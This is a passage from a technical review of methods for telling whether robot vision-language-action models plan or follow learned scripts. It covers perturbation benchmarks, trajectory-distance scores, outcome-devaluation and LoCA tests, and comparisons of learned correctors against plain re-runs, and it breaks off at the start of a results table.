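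The published scores for π0.5 on the new tasks, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRoboRL*, repeat, were 1% or 2%. With the fault corrected, Chen and colleagues measured 11% to 53%. Other differences in set-up may account for some of this gap, because in one group of tasks the score for swapped positions was also higher, at 46.6% instead of 20%. The corrected results for π0.5, from 500 runs per cell, still show a wide gap between nuisance and counterfactual changes:

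| Group of tasks | Unchanged | Instruction paraphrased | Object looks different | Objects swap places | New target or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

Another VLA model, GR00T-N1.7, did worse still when objects swapped places, with at most 2.2% in any group.

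Chen and colleagues also checked that the changed tasks were possible and that the new instructions were being delivered, as every perturbation test should. They wrote a simple program that read the delivered instruction and knew the exact position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 runs of the Object tasks with new targets, on which π0.5 scored 11%.

### Measuring the path

A failed grasp can come from a robot that ignored the change or from one that responded to it and missed. The path helps to tell them apart. Suppose a cup stands 10 cm to the right of the gripper's starting point, and the evaluator moves it to 20 cm. The gripper's sideways position, in centimetres at successive moments, is:

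- original run: 0, 4, 8, 10
- run with the cup moved: 0, 0, 4, 8, 11
- demonstration of the movement now needed: 0, 8, 16, 20

Comparing the first two runs moment by moment gives differences of 0, 4, 4 and 2 cm. They add up to 10 cm, although the arm took almost the same route and merely set off late. Dynamic time warping, which *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses to compare robot trajectories, removes this effect by letting one point on a path match several points on the other. For points aᵢ and bⱼ, the running total is

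D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)],

and the total at the last pair of points is the distance between the paths. Here both zeros in the second run match the single zero in the first. The 4s and 8s match each other, and 11 matches 10, so the distance is 1 cm. The distance from the second run to the needed movement is 18 cm.

If exact repeats of the original task differ from one another by up to 3 cm, a distance of 1 cm means that the robot took its old route. The two distances can also form a single score,

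s = D(old) / [D(old) + D(needed)],

which is 0 for the old path and 1 for the needed one. This run scores 1/19, or about 0.05. Now take a run of 0, 8, 14, 17, which also misses the cup. Its distances are 15 cm from the old path and 5 cm from the needed one, so it scores 0.75. That robot responded to the move and misjudged the distance. Where several routes would work, the evaluator should use the distance to the nearest.

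In *rMuscle* (2026), a simulated two-armed robot lifted a pair of bottles from different starting positions and under different lighting. It succeeded both times, yet the paths had cosine similarities of 0.995 and 0.994, where 1 is the maximum. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, so these high values do not prove that the robot followed a script. In the cup example, the cosine similarity between the original run and the needed movement would be exactly 1, because every number in one is double the corresponding number in the other.

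### What robots do instead

When a robot fails to make the needed movement, its path can be compared with those of all the tasks it learned in training. Chen and colleagues did this for π0.5 after watching 381 runs with a changed scene or instruction. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of the runs and a different task from its training in 15%. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. For 99 of the runs that a person had labelled as a task from training, the team used dynamic time warping to find the nearest training demonstration. In 87 of these runs, that demonstration came from the task the person had named.

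When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot carried out a different task from its training in 21 of 30 runs. This counts against the idea that the robot ignores language, but the words only selected a routine it had already learned.

When the team moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs, so the selected routine was not a fixed list of positions. They then swapped the target with another object and moved that object by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the robot smoothly tracked the wrong object to its new position. The robot chose its task like a script, even though it adjusted its movements like a reactive policy.

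Shifting the target is a weaker test of planning than it seems, because a policy that only tracks objects can pass it. Swapping the target with another object is more informative, because the robot then has to use the instruction to decide which object to follow.

### When only the appearance changes

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus from 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Each variant changes one of seven things: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the noise in the image. Models that had scored around 95% fell below 30% under modest changes. π0 dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different posture, but only to 79.6% when the lighting changed.

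Most of these are nuisance changes, so the drops in performance are poor evidence of a script. *RawVLA* (2026) shows how much performance can depend on vision alone. At one altered contrast setting, the VLA model Qwen3-OFT fell from 97.75% to 15.5%, while Qwen3-PI fell only from 97.65% to 96.5%. The tasks and required movements had not changed. An evaluator who tested only Qwen3-OFT might conclude that it had memorised its movements, when the altered image could explain the whole drop.

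Good scores can be just as misleading. Several models in LIBERO-Plus did well under new lighting, and Fei and colleagues traced this to the camera on the robot's wrist. When they blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both cameras blacked out, the success rate was close to zero. The close-up view from the wrist changes little with the light, so these models could do well without understanding the scene any better than the others.

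Layout changes were more informative once Fei and colleagues separated them by type. Adding objects to the table made little difference to several models, but moving the target sharply reduced success.

Fei and colleagues also gave the models no instruction at all. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object tasks. This doesn't necessarily show scripted behaviour, because most LIBERO scenes go with a single task in training, so a robot could sensibly infer the task from the scene. Naming a different object that is present is a fairer test. When the instruction named tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

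In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues remove this clue by giving each training scene several tasks. There are 600 tasks across 100 scenes, so a robot can no longer tell from the scene alone what to do. Their tests then add difficulties cumulatively, starting with small shifts in position, followed by swapped targets, unfamiliar objects and finally reworded instructions. This helps locate where a robot starts to fail. But a failure at the last level may come from a change introduced earlier, so the evaluator has to compare adjacent levels.

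*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces a benchmark called LIBERO-Gen. High-scoring models both carried on as before when the meaning of the task changed and broke down under trivial changes to the surroundings. The best of them, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new combinations of familiar spatial arrangements but only 21.2% on new combinations of tasks. Poor vision alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it wouldn't make a robot repeat the old task so consistently.

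### Instructions about how to act

Most of these tests change what the robot should do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". Such instructions matter for judging reflection because in many robots one model writes a diagnosis or correction in words and a VLA model has to carry it out.

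Researchers collected 684 failed runs by five VLA models in a simulator. For each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. It then wrote an inverted version of each correction, so that "further to the right" became "further to the left". The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

The models succeeded in 10.2% of reruns with the correction and 8.2% with its opposite, compared with 20.9% of plain retries. With a neutral sentence of similar length, which just asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, they succeeded in 19.7%. The advice therefore lowered the success rate, and by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong.

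Park and colleagues then compared the paths. For each failure, they subtracted the gripper's position under the inverted correction from its position under the real one, and averaged the difference along the direction the correction specified. A positive result means the robot moved further in the direction it was told to. The result was positive in 53.5% of cases, barely above chance, and the median difference was 0.21 cm.

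The researchers suspected the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole run, so they trained the same types of model with added sentences describing each stage of the movement. The share of runs that followed the specified direction rose to 84.4%, and the median difference rose to 1.74 cm. But the success rate after a correction was only 12.1%, compared with 14.4% for a plain retry. The success rate alone would not have shown that these robots had started to respond to advice.

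The improvement was narrow. Park and colleagues built three more tasks in which only the instruction indicated the right way to act. In one, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. In every successful run, with every model, the robot passed over the barrier. In the other two, the models chose the correct end of an object or the correct half of a towel about as often as they would by chance. The added training sentences had mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned sides or parts of objects.

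A robot may diagnose a failure correctly and still repeat it, because the model that moves the arm cannot use the diagnosis. An evaluator who sees a sensible correction in the log but no change in the arm's path should test the model that diagnoses failures and the model that moves the arm separately.

### Passing the test without planning

Newer systems do better on these benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether planning is the reason, because training on more varied data can also improve results.

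Fei and colleagues demonstrated this by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes, without adding a planning component. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.6%, and its score when the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares two models that performed almost equally on the standard tasks. Under visual changes, the one trained to avoid visual shortcuts scored 69.1% and the other 38.2%. The higher-scoring model's training included predicting features of what comes next, so Fei and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner example.

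Models trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks have also improved. The best one compared in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 77.3% on LIBERO-Plus. It scored 88.4% when the camera was moved but 36.6% when the arm started in a different posture, which requires a different path.

Repairs can be very specific. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) describes a repair that mainly fixed a world-action model's trouble with new backgrounds. The repaired model succeeded on 90 background variants that the original had failed, and failed on 8 that the original had passed. This comparison left out the label, such as "light" and a number, that LIBERO-Plus attaches to its instructions. Evaluators need to check exactly which words reach the robot, as the fault in LIBERO-PRO also showed.

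Training can also repair failures under counterfactual changes, which are supposed to expose scripts. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different scenes, so that it could not choose the right movement from the words alone. Its average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, they compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 spread over four layouts. With the object in a position that neither set contained, the robot succeeded 3 times out of 40 after training on the single layout and 35 times out of 40 after training on the varied layouts in pairs. This method doesn't add planning, so a reactive policy could make the same gains.

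The repair worked only for the parts of the instruction that varied in the training data. Before the repair, π0.5 put the bowl in its old place in 29 of 30 runs where the instruction named a new destination, and afterwards it did so in 3 of 30. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, the robot still took the bowl. Every training instruction for that group of tasks had named the same bowl, so the robot could complete them without learning to tell one named object from another.

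Systems that add an explicit planner raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues list results for AI models that direct a VLA model through a harness on LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped positions or new targets. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.1%, compared with 50.0% for the VLA model alone. But both planners used a memory built by exploring each changed task from one starting position. A much smaller planner improved from 18.1% to 71.0% after Liu and colleagues trained it on the same changed tasks from other starting positions, so none of the three planners was dealing with an unforeseen change.

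The small planner's results on LIBERO-Plus are better evidence, because it had not trained on those changes. It scored 72.2% overall and 75.2% when the arm started in a different posture, the change that most single VLA models handle worst. But the VLA model it directs also differs from those single models, so the planner may not be the only reason for the scores.

To make the test harder to pass through training alone, an evaluator can use the training records to find an object, place or goal that never varied, and change it. A reactive policy is then more likely to fall back on a familiar movement. Success would still not prove planning, because networks sometimes generalise well beyond their training. A planner may also fail if its model of the world does not represent what changed. Stronger evidence requires other tests, such as changing what a goal is worth while keeping the scene the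 same, or replacing the target while recording the network's internal activity, as in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

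## Changing the value of the goal or one part of the route

Swapping the target or rewriting the instruction changes the robot's input when it acts, so a reactive policy can respond correctly if its training was broad enough. Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, which may press a lever because they expect food or only because pressing has earned food before. They solved it by keeping the lever the same and changing the food's value to the rat in a separate setting, before it could press again.

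### Outcome devaluation

The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take the lever away and make the food worthless to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they give the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, and carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

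The lever must not deliver food in the last phase. Otherwise, the rat could learn from the unpleasant result to stop pressing, and a drop in pressing would no longer show that the rat had predicted the outcome.

The two predictions follow from what each kind of learner stores. A habit learner keeps one number for each action, its cached value Q, and adjusts it after every reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

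where α sets the speed of learning. After many rewards of 1, Q is close to 1. Nothing in that number records that the reward was food, so spoiling the food leaves it unchanged. A planner stores separately what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and multiplies the two when it has to choose. If pressing produces food nine times out of ten and food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. Once food is worth 0, so is pressing, without a single further press.

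A rat that has just eaten or been ill might also press less because it is sluggish. Experimenters therefore often use two levers that deliver different foods and devalue only one food. The rat study *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* scores the result as

(V − D) / (V + D),

where V is the number of presses for the food that kept its value and D the number for the devalued one. The score is 0 if the rat treats the levers alike and 1 if it gives up the devalued food completely.

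Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, ran this experiment on simulated rats controlled by a model of the relevant brain areas. Before devaluation, the rats pressed the two levers an average of 7.96 and 10.43 times in two minutes. After the second food lost its value, they pressed them 25.11 and 0.25 times, a score of 0.98. In another version, the researchers disabled the part of the model that links levers to the current value of foods. Those rats pressed the levers 9.34 and 8.71 times, a score of 0.03. Both groups had learned to press almost equally often by the end of training, so the difference could not be seen in their ordinary performance.

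The amount of training can matter too. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that rats responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after very long training, and later studies replicated this. The effect may not carry over to other learners. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining. They propose a devaluation experiment that compares a briefly trained copy of an AI agent with an otherwise identical copy trained at length, but they have not run it.

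The closest result for a language model comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze one step at a time, with the whole maze visible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps were towards the key. This is not a true devaluation test, because the model had not first earned anything with the key in these mazes and could see that the door was gone. It also reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so a model can navigate competently and still go after a useless object.

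### A local change that alters the whole route

Devaluation tests a choice between single actions. A robot usually needs many actions to reach its goal, so what it learns about the goal has to affect decisions it makes far from the goal. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test in *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) measures whether this happens.

The test takes place in a space with a goal at each end. In the first phase, goal 1 gives a reward of 4 and goal 2 gives a reward of 2, and the agent trains until its behaviour has settled. In the second phase, the reward at goal 1 drops to 1. The agent always starts close to goal 1, behind a one-way passage, so it learns of the lower reward but can't go back out. In the third phase, it starts between the two goals.

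Suppose the robot starts 12 steps from each reward, and every step reduces a reward's value by 3%, the rate van Seijen and colleagues used in their grid world. At the starting point, each reward is then worth 0.97¹², or about 69%, of its full value.

| | Value of heading for goal 1 | Value of heading for goal 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learner after the first phase | 4 × 0.69 = 2.78 | 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 | Goal 1 |
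| Cached values after the local change | 2.78 | 1.39 | Goal 1 |
| Planner after the local change | 1 × 0.69 = 0.69 | 1.39 | Goal 2 |

The cached values at the starting point are out of date because such a learner updates only the value of the step it has just taken, moving that value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next position. In the second phase it takes no steps outside the passage, so no value outside changes. In the third phase it has to walk to goal 1 repeatedly while the lower value spreads back along the route. The planner changes one entry in its model, the reward at goal 1, and recomputes the rest.

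Van Seijen and colleagues measure the delay as regret. They pause training at regular intervals to measure the fraction f of test runs that end at the better goal, then add up (1 − f) times the number of training steps between tests. With a test every 1,000 steps and fractions of 0, 0.5 and then 1, the regret is 1,500. In their grid world, the planner's regret was 0. Q-learning, a standard method that caches values, had a regret of 39,520, and Sarsa(λ), which updates the values of many earlier steps at once, had 14,920.

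The LoCA test also separates planning from fast learning. Van Seijen and colleagues slowed the planner's learning to a tenth of its normal speed. When it was trained on the changed task from scratch, its regret was 78,790, worse than Q-learning's 68,250, but it still scored 0 in the LoCA test.

### Planners that failed

Systems that plan can still fail this test. The game-playing system MuZero did not adapt well even on a simple task. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think this is partly because MuZero also relies on cached values, which it updates only for situations it has recently visited.

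Wan and colleagues simplified the test. An agent passes if it performs near-optimally from anywhere in the space while still training only around goal 1. If it never mastered the original task, they draw no conclusion. They first compared three simple learners that all had a model of a grid world and did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. The second updated values only for its current position, and the third had learned a two-step model that assumed the learner would keep behaving as before. After the change, these two mostly wandered back and forth. They earned less than a cached-value learner, which kept collecting the reduced reward at goal 1, so comparing earnings alone would have ranked it above two learners with models.

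Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn to predict the future from camera images. Each controlled a simulated two-bar arm that had to hold its tip over one of two targets in opposite corners. Neither system adapted to the changed reward. Both learn from a store of past experience. When the researchers kept the old experience in the store, DreamerV2's model continued to predict too high a reward at the changed target. When they cleared it, the model predicted that reward correctly but lost its predictions of the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet's results were similar. These failures therefore came from faulty models and do not show that the systems made no use of predictions.

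These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) used separate models for different parts of the space, so that learning about one part did not erase or distort the models of the others. With these, PlaNet, Dreamer and a third system adapted effectively. Passing LoCA is still a narrow achievement. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) stresses that LoCA tests only one capability, applying new information to places the agent has not recently visited, and is not meant as a general benchmark.

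### Habits that imitate planning

A devaluation test gives one informative measurement, because the outcome can lose its value unexpectedly only once. Neuroscientists wanted a test they could repeat hundreds of times, and many adopted the two-step task. On each trial, a person chooses action A or B. Action A leads to state a in 70% of trials and to state b in the other 30%, and action B has the opposite odds. In each state the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time.

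The informative trials have a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b and gets a reward. A simple cached-value learner repeats A, because A came before a reward. A planner switches to B, because B usually leads to b, which now looks promising. Researchers took this switch as a sign of planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a habit can produce it too. They simulated several learners on a simplified version in which the usual transition happened 80% of the time. One state paid off in 80% of trials and the other in 20%, and the two swapped every 50 trials. One of their learners treated the result of the previous trial as a cue and learned a fixed response to each of four cues:

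- reward in a: choose A
- reward in b: choose B
- no reward in a: choose B
- no reward in b: choose A

After a rare transition and a reward in b, this learner chooses B, as the planner does. It has learned over many swaps that B tends to be rewarded after a reward in b, so it chooses B without predicting where B will lead. It doesn't need to change its cached values when the states swap again.

This imitator can be detected because its choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's depends on several earlier ones. Akam and colleagues' second imitator avoids that weakness by keeping an estimate of which state is currently good and updating it after every trial. If both states are equally likely to be good at first, one reward in a raises the probability that a is the good state to 80%. A fixed rule then selects A when a is probably good and B when b is. This imitator earned about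 as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had sessions of 10,000 simulated trials, whereas people typically complete about 200.

The standard analysis had a separate flaw that, in the simplified task, made even the simplest cached-value learner seem to take account of rare transitions. The learner tended to choose the better action when its stored values differed clearly, and better actions are more often followed by a usual transition and a reward. This correlation looked like planning in the analysis. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the error.

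The objection is weaker for most human experiments, because people do few trials and are usually told beforehand how the task works. It is much stronger for animals with long training, and stronger still for a robot that has practised in simulation for millions of steps. If goals often changed value during that practice, the robot may have learned a fixed response to each kind of change. Akam and colleagues acknowledge that their second imitator has a world model of a sort, since it represents which state is good. But it doesn't compare the consequences of its actions, so it doesn't meet the definition of planning used here.

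One remedy is to let the transitions reverse as well, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to b. A reward in b then no longer indicates which action to choose. A planner only has to update its record of where each action leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such a version for this reason. A learner could still imitate planning by acquiring a response to every combination of good state and current transitions, but it would need a more complicated rule. Limiting practice also helps, since the imitators need many swaps to learn their rules and a first, unannounced devaluation gives them no earlier swaps to learn from.

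A learner that uses a successor representation can pass a devaluation test without searching for a route. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* describes this representation as one of three ways to model navigation, falling between cached values and a search through a map. The learner stores which places tend to follow each action and, separately, what each place is worth. Suppose it has learned that turning left outside the bedroom leads to the kitchen. If the kitchen loses its value, turning left loses its value at once. But if the learner discovers a locked door just outside the kitchen, its stored prediction for the bedroom doesn't change, and it turns left again. An evaluator therefore needs to change part of the route as well as the value of the goal.

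### Running the tests on a household robot

No one appears to have published a devaluation test on a household robot or a VLA model, or a blocked-route test in which the robot learns of the obstacle separately. The closest robot experiments used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, in an arena of 2.6 by 9.5 metres. In *How to reduce computation time while sparing performance during robot navigation?* (2020), Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues gave it a planner, a cached-value learner and a controller that chose between them. After 1,600 actions, they moved the reward. In simulation, the cached-value learner alone took longer to recover than the planner alone. In *Reducing computational cost during robot navigation and human-robot interaction* (2022), they also added walls. Over ten runs, the real robot switched between the two systems in the same pattern as in simulation.

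Because the robot went on receiving rewards after each change, a quick recovery could reflect fast learning rather than planning. The controller's switching between the planner and cached values is more useful to an evaluator. The planner took over soon after the robot first found the reward, but by about the 800th action the cached values had become good enough, and the controller increasingly used them because they took less computation. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether this robot plans, depending on how early they tested it.

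In a devaluation test at home, suppose the robot has learned that juice is in the left cupboard and milk in the right, and that either satisfies the request "bring me a drink". The evaluator lets it discover in another room that the juice has gone off, then repeats the request in the kitchen with both cupboards closed. The evaluator stops each trial when the robot reaches for a door, before it can see a carton, and restores its memory before the next trial. If the robot chose juice in 11 of 20 trials before the change and 2 of 20 afterwards, its score (milk choices minus juice choices, divided by the number of trials) rises from −0.1 to 0.8. To control for a preference for one side, the evaluator repeats the test with a fresh copy of the robot and spoils the milk instead. In control runs, the robot visits the other room and finds fresh juice.

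The request must not mention the spoiled juice, or the test will measure whether the robot follows a new instruction. The evaluator should also put both cartons on a table and check that the robot now picks the milk. If it doesn't, it never registered the change, and its choice of cupboard is not evidence about whether it plans. A VLA model without memory cannot retain information about the change from one room to the next, so its failure would not show whether it plans.

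The blocked-route test needs two ways into the kitchen. From the bedroom, the robot normally turns left at a junction and takes the short route to the front door, but it could turn right and take a longer route to the back door. The evaluator carries the robot to a spot just outside the front door, lets it find the door locked, and carries it back to the bedroom. A planner with an accurate map should now turn right at the junction, while a robot following a stored route turns left and changes course only at the door. Even a scripted response to obstacles could produce that change of course, so the evaluator scores the first turn. Neither the door nor the kitchen should be visible from the junction, because *Solving the detour problem in navigation* notes that an animal that can see its goal along another path can simply approach it.

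The robot might also have learned a rule such as "after a locked door, take the other corridor". To check, the evaluator can lock the bathroom door in some runs and see whether the robot still turns left for the kitchen, as a planner should. For a stricter test, the evaluator can use movable partitions to swap which corridor leads to which kitchen door, then let the robot explore only the rearranged part. With the front door locked, a planner should now turn left, while a robot following the rule would still turn right.

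Many mobile robots navigate by searching a stored map. They should pass this test easily, but passing shows only that they plan their paths. If a robot with a map fails, the evaluator should check the map before concluding that the robot doesn't plan. If the map still shows the front door as open, the problem is probably in perception or memory, as with the simulated arm. If the map shows the door as locked and the robot turns left anyway, it didn't use that information to choose its route.

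## Comparing error correction with a plain second try

A robot that fails, corrects itself and then completes the task might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. Most learned controllers pick their actions partly at random, so the same robot can fail and succeed from the same starting position. If its chance of success is 50% on every run, about half of its failures would be followed by success on a second run with no correction.

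Plain second tries can work well on real robots too. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports sessions in which a robot repeatedly placed and retrieved a cube using fixed control software. Of the 13 placing attempts that came straight after a failed one, 8 succeeded. To find out what a correction adds, an evaluator therefore needs placebo re-runs, which start from the same conditions as the failed run and include no intervention.

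### A learned corrector and a scripted retreat

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, using four simulated tasks and the VLA model π0.5 with its weights unchanged. When they ran the model three times from the same scene without intervening, the outcomes differed in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. This variation came from the random numbers that the model uses to pick its actions, not from the simulator. When the researchers fixed those numbers as well, all three runs agreed in each of 100 scenes.

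The correction system starts with a monitor that looks for stalls. Once a run has lasted 20% longer than the time by which three quarters of successful runs finish, the monitor checks whether the arms have almost stopped moving. In 400 runs without intervention, it caught all 208 failures but also fired in 18% of the successful runs.

After an alarm, a small neural network controls the arms for 40 steps and then returns control to π0.5. This corrector receives only the 14 joint angles, so it has no information about the objects. It learned from 116 rescues by a planner that could read exact object positions from the simulator. To check that each rescue was needed, the researchers replayed the run several times with and without it, and kept the rescue only if the robot mostly failed on its own.

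The comparison is a scripted retreat that involves no learning. It moves the arms back towards where they were 120 steps earlier and resembles Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack.

Sheng and colleagues ran each task's 324 scenes three times with the corrector and three times without, which gave 972 pairs per task and 3,888 in total. The table also shows the results of placebo re-runs.

| Task | Success without correction | Failures that became successes (corrector / placebo) | Successes that became failures (corrector / placebo) | Net change in points (95% interval) |
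|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 63.5% / 43.2% | 29.1% / 36.8% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% / 43.3% | 25.2% / 27.9% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | 22.5% / 20.8% | 30.4% / 33.6% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | 21.5% / 21.5% | 44.2% / 41.8% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

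Only the hammer task showed a detectable gain from the corrector, although the intervals leave room for small gains on the others. The QR code task shows why the placebo, a plain re-run, matters. The corrector appeared to rescue 40.7% of failed runs, but 43.3% succeeded on a plain re-run. Even on the hammer task, a plain re-run achieved about two thirds of the corrector's apparent rescue rate.

### Rescues minus breakages

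A correction can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If b is the success rate without correction, the overall effect is

net change = rescue rate × (1 − b) − breakage rate × b.

Out of 1,000 runs of the hammer task, 540 would succeed without correction and 460 would fail. The corrector turns 292 of the failures (63.5%) into successes. It also turns 157 of the successes (29.1%) into failures, so the net gain is 135 successful runs, or 13.5 percentage points.

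At the placebo rates, a second run rescues 43.2% of the 460 failures and breaks 36.8% of the 540 successes. Both come to 199 runs, so the net change is zero, as it must be when the same controller runs the same scenes twice. Subtracting the placebo therefore leaves the 13.5 points unchanged, but it changes the explanation of where they come from. Compared with a plain re-run, the corrector rescued about 20 percentage points more of the failures and broke about 8 points fewer of the successes.

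The formula also implies that a correction helps only if the rescue rate divided by the breakage rate is greater than b/(1 − b). A robot that already succeeds 90% of the time therefore needs a rescue rate more than nine times its breakage rate.

A correction can make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded, and studies that correct only failed runs can't detect this. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a failure and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini turned the sentence into a short push, which the software added to the robot's own movements. In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, the robot succeeded in 41 of 50 runs without help. The push recovered 5 of the 9 failures, which would have brought the total to 46 if the robot had used it only after failing. But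 when applied to all 50 runs, the push also caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail, and the total fell to 38.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their other simulated results, such as 65 recoveries from 139 failures, include chance recoveries and that they ran no plain retries. Their tests on a real arm are more convincing because they applied the correction in every trial, so the results include any successes it turned into failures. After they moved the robot's base, the arm picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials without correction and in all 30 with it, in each of two conditions. A second try is unlikely to explain a change that large.

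The formula also gives the expected gain from a complete restart. Suppose the robot could recognise at the end of a hammer run that it had failed, and someone then put the objects back for another attempt. Restarting only failed runs cannot turn a success into a failure, so the expected gain is 43.2% of 46%, or 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the corrector. Sheng and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend it as the first comparison wherever a robot can detect failure and reset the scene.

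### No detected difference is not equivalence

On the hammer task, the scripted retreat raised success by 14.9 points when the monitor triggered it and by 15.3 points when a timer did, both slightly more than the corrector's gain. Pausing the arms or sending them a constant action changed success by less than two points, so interrupting the robot was not enough by itself. When the planner used to train the corrector took over at every alarm, success fell by about 15 points, even though the planner knew where everything was. The researchers did not save the paired results and treat this figure only as a sign of the direction of the effect.

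Failing to find a difference between the retreat and the corrector is weaker evidence that they are equally good than showing that any difference is small. For example, an interval for the difference that runs from −3 to +7 points includes zero, but also a seven-point advantage. Before the test, Sheng and colleagues decided to call two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lay between −5 and +5 points.

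The first comparison gave mixed results. The success rate with the timed retreat was 0.7 points higher than with the corrector, and the interval, −2.6 to 4.0, passed the test. However, the researchers had launched the two sets of runs separately, and the success rate without any correction varied by 14.5 points over eleven launches with identical code and scenes. They therefore also compared each method's gain over the uncorrected runs from its own launch. This second interval extended beyond five points, so under their rule they could report only that they had detected no difference.

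They then repeated the experiment with all the methods in one launch. Again they detected no difference between the timed retreat and the corrector, but could not establish that the two were equivalent. The standard for equivalence was generous, since its five-point margin is more than a third of the corrector's gain.

The corrector may also have learned to back the arm away before trying again, as the planner did in the routines that produced 27 of the 87 rescues the researchers kept from the first three tasks. The corrector had no camera, so its failure to beat a script is weak evidence about systems that examine the scene and diagnose the problem.

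The retreat can do harm. When Sheng and colleagues used it for placing one object to the left of another, it turned successful runs into failures 12.6 percentage points more often than a plain re-run did, though the estimate is imprecise. On a physical robot, a badly timed retreat could also cause a collision.

### Does the diagnosis add anything?

A robot that retries with a written diagnosis gets a second attempt, information about the particular failure, and often some general advice about the task. Comparing it with a plain retry doesn't separate the effect of the general advice from the effect of the information about the failure. To isolate the effect of that information, an evaluator can keep the retry but replace the diagnosis with one from a different failure.

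In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested error correction with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small AI model that wrote programs for a simulated arm to lift or stack cubes. After a failed run, fixed rules assigned one of 14 labels to the failure, and a lookup table supplied matching advice, such as an instruction to lift the object after grasping it. The simulator then restored the original scene and the model wrote a new program, up to five times.

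All methods started from the same 252 failures:

| What the model received before each retry | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 68.3% |
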